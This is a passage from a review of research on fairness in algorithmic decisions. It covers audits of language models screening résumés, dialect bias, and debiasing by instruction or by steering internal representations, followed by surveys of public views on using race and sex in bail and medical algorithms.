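Chen and Xiao also show that an audit can easily produce a false alarm. When they forced the models to choose between two résumés, the models appeared to select minority applicants at only 39% of the rate for Anglo applicants, well below the four-fifths guideline. The models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with a neutral extra section to résumés with any of the ethnic sections. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the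 apparent discrimination disappeared.

Tan and colleagues avoided the worst of these problems, but their second test has a weakness. It counts how often each group gets the top score for a job, so a single point out of 100 can decide the result. A one-point difference matters to an employer who interviews only the top scorers, but hardly matters to one who interviews everybody above 70.

A change in the decision also doesn't prove that the model used ethnicity. An employer could reasonably value a robotics club, and a model that does so will favour the group whose résumés mention one. Tan and colleagues reply that the ranking of groups was similar across different kinds of occupation. They also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and the Chinese version won most often. None of the job descriptions required a language, but Mandarin may be useful at work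 in Singapore, so this test doesn't fully separate the value of the language skill from what it reveals about ethnicity.

Removing names can change scores for reasons unrelated to race or sex. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One model scored an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower when the résumé had a name from any of three racial groups. Another scored a well-qualified applicant for a human resources job higher when the résumé had a name of either gender. Deleting the name would raise the first score and lower the second without closing any gap between groups.

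Dialect is harder to remove from a text than a name. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on texts in African American English and standard American English, without stating the writer's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers, against 62.1% of speakers of standard English, and in murder cases they chose the death penalty for 27.7%, against 22.8%. When asked openly about black people, the newer models gave favourable answers, so a test that named the group would have missed the problem. The models are now old, and the trials gave them almost no information besides the defendant's dialect.

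### Telling a model to ignore the attribute

An employer that can't remove every clue to an applicant's race and sex might tell the model to disregard them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions work in simple tests but fail in more realistic ones. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the best tenth of applicants, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, unlike the models in Singapore, which more often favoured men. Clues as slight as the applicant's college were enough to produce the bias, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it.

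Asking models for reasons does not solve the problem either. In the Singapore audit, the average difference between the most and least favoured groups was 7.2 points when models had to give a short explanation before each verdict, compared with 6.5 when they did not. Some models improved and others got worse, so the increase may be due to chance.

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, and they found directions in these lists that correspond to race and to gender. They moved every applicant to the same neutral position along those directions. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, with little loss of performance on other tasks. This resembles Pope and Sydnor's averaging method, except that it averages out the model's own representation of the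 applicant's group.

Such an experiment is better evidence that a model uses race than the fact that a program can read race from the model's internal numbers. If changing the representation of race changes who gets an interview, the representation was affecting the decision.

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) did a similar experiment with smaller models and found that instructions did not remove their bias either. One model admitted 26% more white than black applicants to an imaginary university. Averaging out its representation of race reduced the bias by 37% to 57%. But the representation could change with the format of the question, so a correction that works for one application form may fail on a redesigned one. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer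 that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

### Where identical treatment is the mistake

Language models also answer questions about groups, and the correct answer sometimes depends on which group the question names. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies only to men. A model that gives the same answer for both sexes is wrong about one of them. Similarly, a chatbot that says the FBI must set the same push-up minimum for men and women is wrong about the law, as Jay Bauer's case shows.

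Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all, and gave them to ten models. Some questions have factual answers, such as whether a law treats two groups differently. Others depend on values, such as whether calling a Muslim a terrorist does more harm than calling a girl one. The researchers measured whether the models drew distinctions where they should and whether they avoided drawing them elsewhere. They needed both measures because a model that always treats groups differently would do well on the first.

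Models that did well on established tests of fairness could still do poorly on these questions, and instructions meant to reduce bias could make their answers worse. Most established tests reward a model for giving the same answer whichever group a question names, so a developer who relies on them may train the model to ignore differences that matter. The value questions are more open to dispute, because someone has to decide which distinctions are appropriate. The study also doesn't support using sex in a credit score, because a model can correctly state that the draft applies only to men and still assess a loan without using the applicant's sex.

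## Surveys and experiments on how people judge the rule

Some people object to using race or sex in a decision whatever the results. If most of the public shares this objection, proof that a model using these attributes is more accurate, or even that it helps women, may not persuade them. Researchers have tested how common the objection is and how easily people give it up. Much of the evidence comes from the United States and concerns the courts. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, including 23 from the United States and 11 on criminal justice. The most recent surveys concern medicine.

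### Which inputs people consider fair

In their 2016 survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues questioned 100 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They asked about nine facts that a court might use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. For each fact, respondents said whether it was fair to use, whether it would be fair if it made the prediction more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. The table shows five of the nine facts.

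| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair if it raises black people's risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Sex | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Most respondents rejected the use of race and sex at first, but the share who accepted each at least doubled when the question mentioned accuracy. The same people answered all three questions, so some may have changed their answer because the second question gave them a reason to. Only three of the 100 respondents were black, so the survey is poor evidence of the views of the people whom racial scoring has hurt most.

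In 2018, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked similar questions in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They surveyed 200 people about the Florida court records used in the first survey and 200 about police stops in New York. Race and sex were again among the least acceptable features. Men and women gave similar answers, but very conservative respondents rated features as fairer than very liberal ones did. Very liberal respondents also lowered their ratings much more when a feature widened the gap between groups.

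Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such judgements in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). They surveyed 576 Americans, 196 from Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel chosen to resemble the national population. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in a bail decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. None of the ten was race or sex.

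About 95% of the Mechanical Turk respondents thought it fair to use the current charge or the defendant's own criminal record. Majorities thought it unfair to use attitudes to crime (51%), the safety of the neighbourhood (64%), the criminal records of family and friends (67%), social life (70%) or schooling (71%). The rule against protected attributes allows a model to use all five, so it addresses only part of what people find unfair.

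Respondents also rated eight properties of each feature. Relevance best predicted whether they called the feature fair, with each extra point multiplying the odds by 2.47. The odds rose by 18% to 29% for each extra point on reliability, on whether the defendant could choose to change the feature, and on whether it could cause the defendant to breach bail. They fell by 5% a point for how private the feature was and by 16% a point for the risk of a vicious cycle, as when longer sentences for people with convicted friends give more people convicted friends. Whether using the feature hurts protected groups and whether belonging to such a group causes the feature are the properties closest to discrimination law, but neither made a significant difference.

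To measure how far respondents agreed, the researchers used

agreement = 1 + (Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k,

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i and k is the number of possible answers. The result is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are evenly spread. With answers grouped into unfair, neutral and fair, agreement was 0.78 for the current charge but only 0.29 for schooling. It was 0.14 for personality, which 46% called fair and 44% unfair.

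A single formula based on the eight property ratings predicted whether a Mechanical Turk respondent would call a feature fair 88% of the time. Always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people reason in much the same way and disagree mostly about facts, especially about what causes what. If so, better data on causes could settle many of their disputes. But people may call a feature irrelevant because they dislike it. Property ratings were almost the same in a survey that never mentioned fairness, which rules out the fairness question as an influence on the ratings, but dislike of a feature could still have affected them.

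### What it costs to drop unpopular features

The 2016 paper defines the process fairness of a model with a set of features S as

(number of people who consider every feature in S fair) / (number of people asked).

Adding a feature can never raise the share of respondents who accept everything a model uses, and that share is at most 21% for any model that uses race. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine features. The most accurate model was right 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of respondents accepted everything it used. A model that used only the number of past offences was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% accepted it. None of the models accepted by more than 90% of respondents used age, sex or race, and the most accurate of them was right 64.5% of the time. A model with no features was right 55.6% of the time, so requiring more than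 90% acceptance gave up over a quarter of the accuracy the features could add.

Most of that loss seems to come from leaving out age. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues relaxed the requirement step by step in 2018, accuracy jumped once the model could use age, and the remaining features added little. Respondents objected more to using race and sex than to using age, but a court could leave out both race and sex and lose much less accuracy than by leaving out age.

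The popular models also had similar error rates for white and non-white defendants. In these data, the features that people accepted revealed little about race, but that is not true everywhere. The measure suits short lists better than long ones. If 99% of people accept each of 100 features and their objections are unrelated, only 37% accept the whole list.

### Whether the objection gives way

In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers gave different information to different people so that they didn't have to ask anyone twice. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 American adults who were representative by sex, age and ethnicity. Participants read about a tool that would help judges decide whom to release before trial. Half chose between a race-blind and a race-specific version, and the other half chose between a gender-blind and a gender-specific one.

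Among those who received no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, including 76% who strongly preferred it, and 65% preferred the gender-blind one. This group had only 126 people, about 63 for each question, so the margins of error are roughly 7 points for race and 12 for gender. The murder of George Floyd two months earlier may have strengthened feelings about race.

Another 120 people first read a short argument, attributed to experts, that a blind tool could harm the protected group. For race, the argument was that uneven policing leads a race-blind tool to overestimate black defendants' risk. For gender, it was that women commit fewer violent crimes, so a gender-blind tool overestimates their risk.

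The researchers scored answers from −3 (strongly prefer blind) to 3 (strongly prefer specific). After the passage, the average was close to zero for both race and gender. The shift was clear for race (p < 0.001) and only just significant for gender (p = 0.048). An average near zero can mean that people have no preference or that they are evenly split, so it doesn't show that a majority would accept the use of race. Separate surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers found shifts of similar size.

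Another 613 people were shown invented release rates instead of the argument. The blind tool always released half of each group. The tool that used race (or gender) released 30%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 70% of black (or female) defendants and, respectively, 70%, 55%, 50%, 45% or 30% of white (or male) defendants. Support for this tool rose with the share of black or female defendants it released. People who were told that the race-specific tool would release fewer black defendants answered almost exactly like those who were told nothing. This suggests that many people assume a tool that uses race will hurt black defendants, and reject it partly for that reason.

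Nyarko and colleagues conclude that a large share of the public values blindness as a way to protect disadvantaged groups, and would give it up where it fails to protect them. Some of their data complicate this conclusion. The figures never raised support for the race-specific tool as much as the written argument did, even when that tool released 70% of black defendants. The researchers suggest that people found the argument easier to relate to. Another possible explanation is that the blind tool in the figures already treated the groups equally, which gave anyone who wanted equal results a reason to keep it. The argument also described the blind tool as inaccurate. Many people who chose the race-specific tool after reading the argument wrote that this tool would predict better, and only two clearly said they wanted more black defendants released.

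The researchers also offered everyone two reasons for a blind tool and asked which was closer to their own view. In the group without further information, 25% chose the reason about protecting black or female defendants, and the rest chose the reason that it is wrong to categorise people by race or gender. The written argument had a larger effect on people who chose the first reason, but it also changed some of the others' views on using race. Their principle was evidently not absolute, but they may still have believed in it for its own sake, just as a person can think that lying is wrong in itself and still lie to prevent something worse. The written argument was also one-sided, and people answered straight after reading it.

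An earlier study by Harrison and colleagues (2020), summarised by Nyarko and colleagues, suggests that people's objection to using race does not depend entirely on the consequences. Respondents generally preferred a race-blind algorithm even if it was less accurate for one racial group or led to unequal chances of bail. They were split only when the race-blind algorithm wrongly labelled people as dangerous more often in one group than in the other.

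### Patients and race

Survey respondents are far more willing to accept the use of race in medicine than in bail decisions. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 survey of 1,750 American adults, weighted to match the population. About 80% preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, and 20% preferred that race be left out. The share who wanted race left out was higher among Hispanic (30%) and black respondents (29%) than among Asian and white respondents (17% each).

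The wording probably helped, since few people want a doctor to ignore information. When the researchers reversed the question, 22% of respondents agreed that a doctor should never use their race, and only 50% disagreed.

Adibi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine*, surveyed 994 volunteers in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. Only 13% agreed that doctors should never use race or ethnicity. For lung, kidney and heart calculators, 40% to 48% preferred a version with race, while 17% to 28% preferred one without it. The results were similar across racial groups and among people who had experienced racism in healthcare. But 22% to 43%, depending on the calculator, felt that its racial categories did not represent them well.

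Medical societies, by contrast, have removed race from several formulas. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a survey of 66 American lung specialists in which 64% preferred the race-averaged lung equations and 9% recommended the race-specific ones. In the multinational survey, 28% of the public preferred the race-averaged equations and 40% the race-specific ones.

Replacing race with a proxy may make patients less comfortable. In the American survey, 9% were uncomfortable with a cancer calculator that used race, 22% with one that used their postcode and 39% with one that used their income. The multinational survey also found more discomfort with postcodes than with race. Among the American respondents, 31% were uncomfortable if a doctor used race without asking, but only 8% if the doctor explained how and why. In the same survey, 9% remembered a doctor ever telling them that race had played a part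 in a decision.

No single survey included the same question about both bail and medicine, so part of the contrast may come from differences in wording. It may also arise because a doctor predicts risk to help the patient, while a court may use the prediction to lock the defendant up. Lenders and employers predict mainly for their own benefit, so applicants may react more like the bail respondents, though a woman whose credit score would improve if the model used her sex might react differently.

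### Keeping the rule because people trust it

Surveys can show whether people will accept a practice and what might change their minds, but not whether the practice is right, because a majority can approve of an injustice. Discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from majorities. Diao and colleagues likewise write that patients' preferences alone don't justify either including or excluding race.

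Public acceptance can still be a reason to keep a rule. According to *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), people are more willing to support an unfair outcome if they feel the process was fair. If a blind model turns a woman down for a loan, she knows that the lender did not deduct points for her sex, and she needs no statistics to understand the rule. With an aware model, she must trust that the lender measured the effect of sex correctly and used it honestly, which a dishonest lender would also claim. Nyarko and colleagues warn that abandoning the norm of blindness could make deliberate discrimination easier. They suggest keeping blindness as the default and demanding strong evidence for any exception. That would sacrifice little accuracy where race and sex hardly improve the predictions, as in the Florida records.

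The argument is weaker where blindness does serious harm. If a gender-blind tool keeps women in jail when a more accurate one would release them, they lose their freedom for the sake of other people's confidence in the court. That confidence may not last, since support for blind tools fell sharply once people read about such harm. In medicine, trust may even be a reason to reject the rule, because most patients are comfortable with the use of race, and an explanation from the doctor reassures many of those who object.

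Both sides also rely on what people say about hypothetical tools, but trust matters to a court or clinic mainly because it affects what people do. Hospitals removed race from their kidney equations at different times, so researchers could check whether patients became more likely to keep appointments or follow advice after the change.
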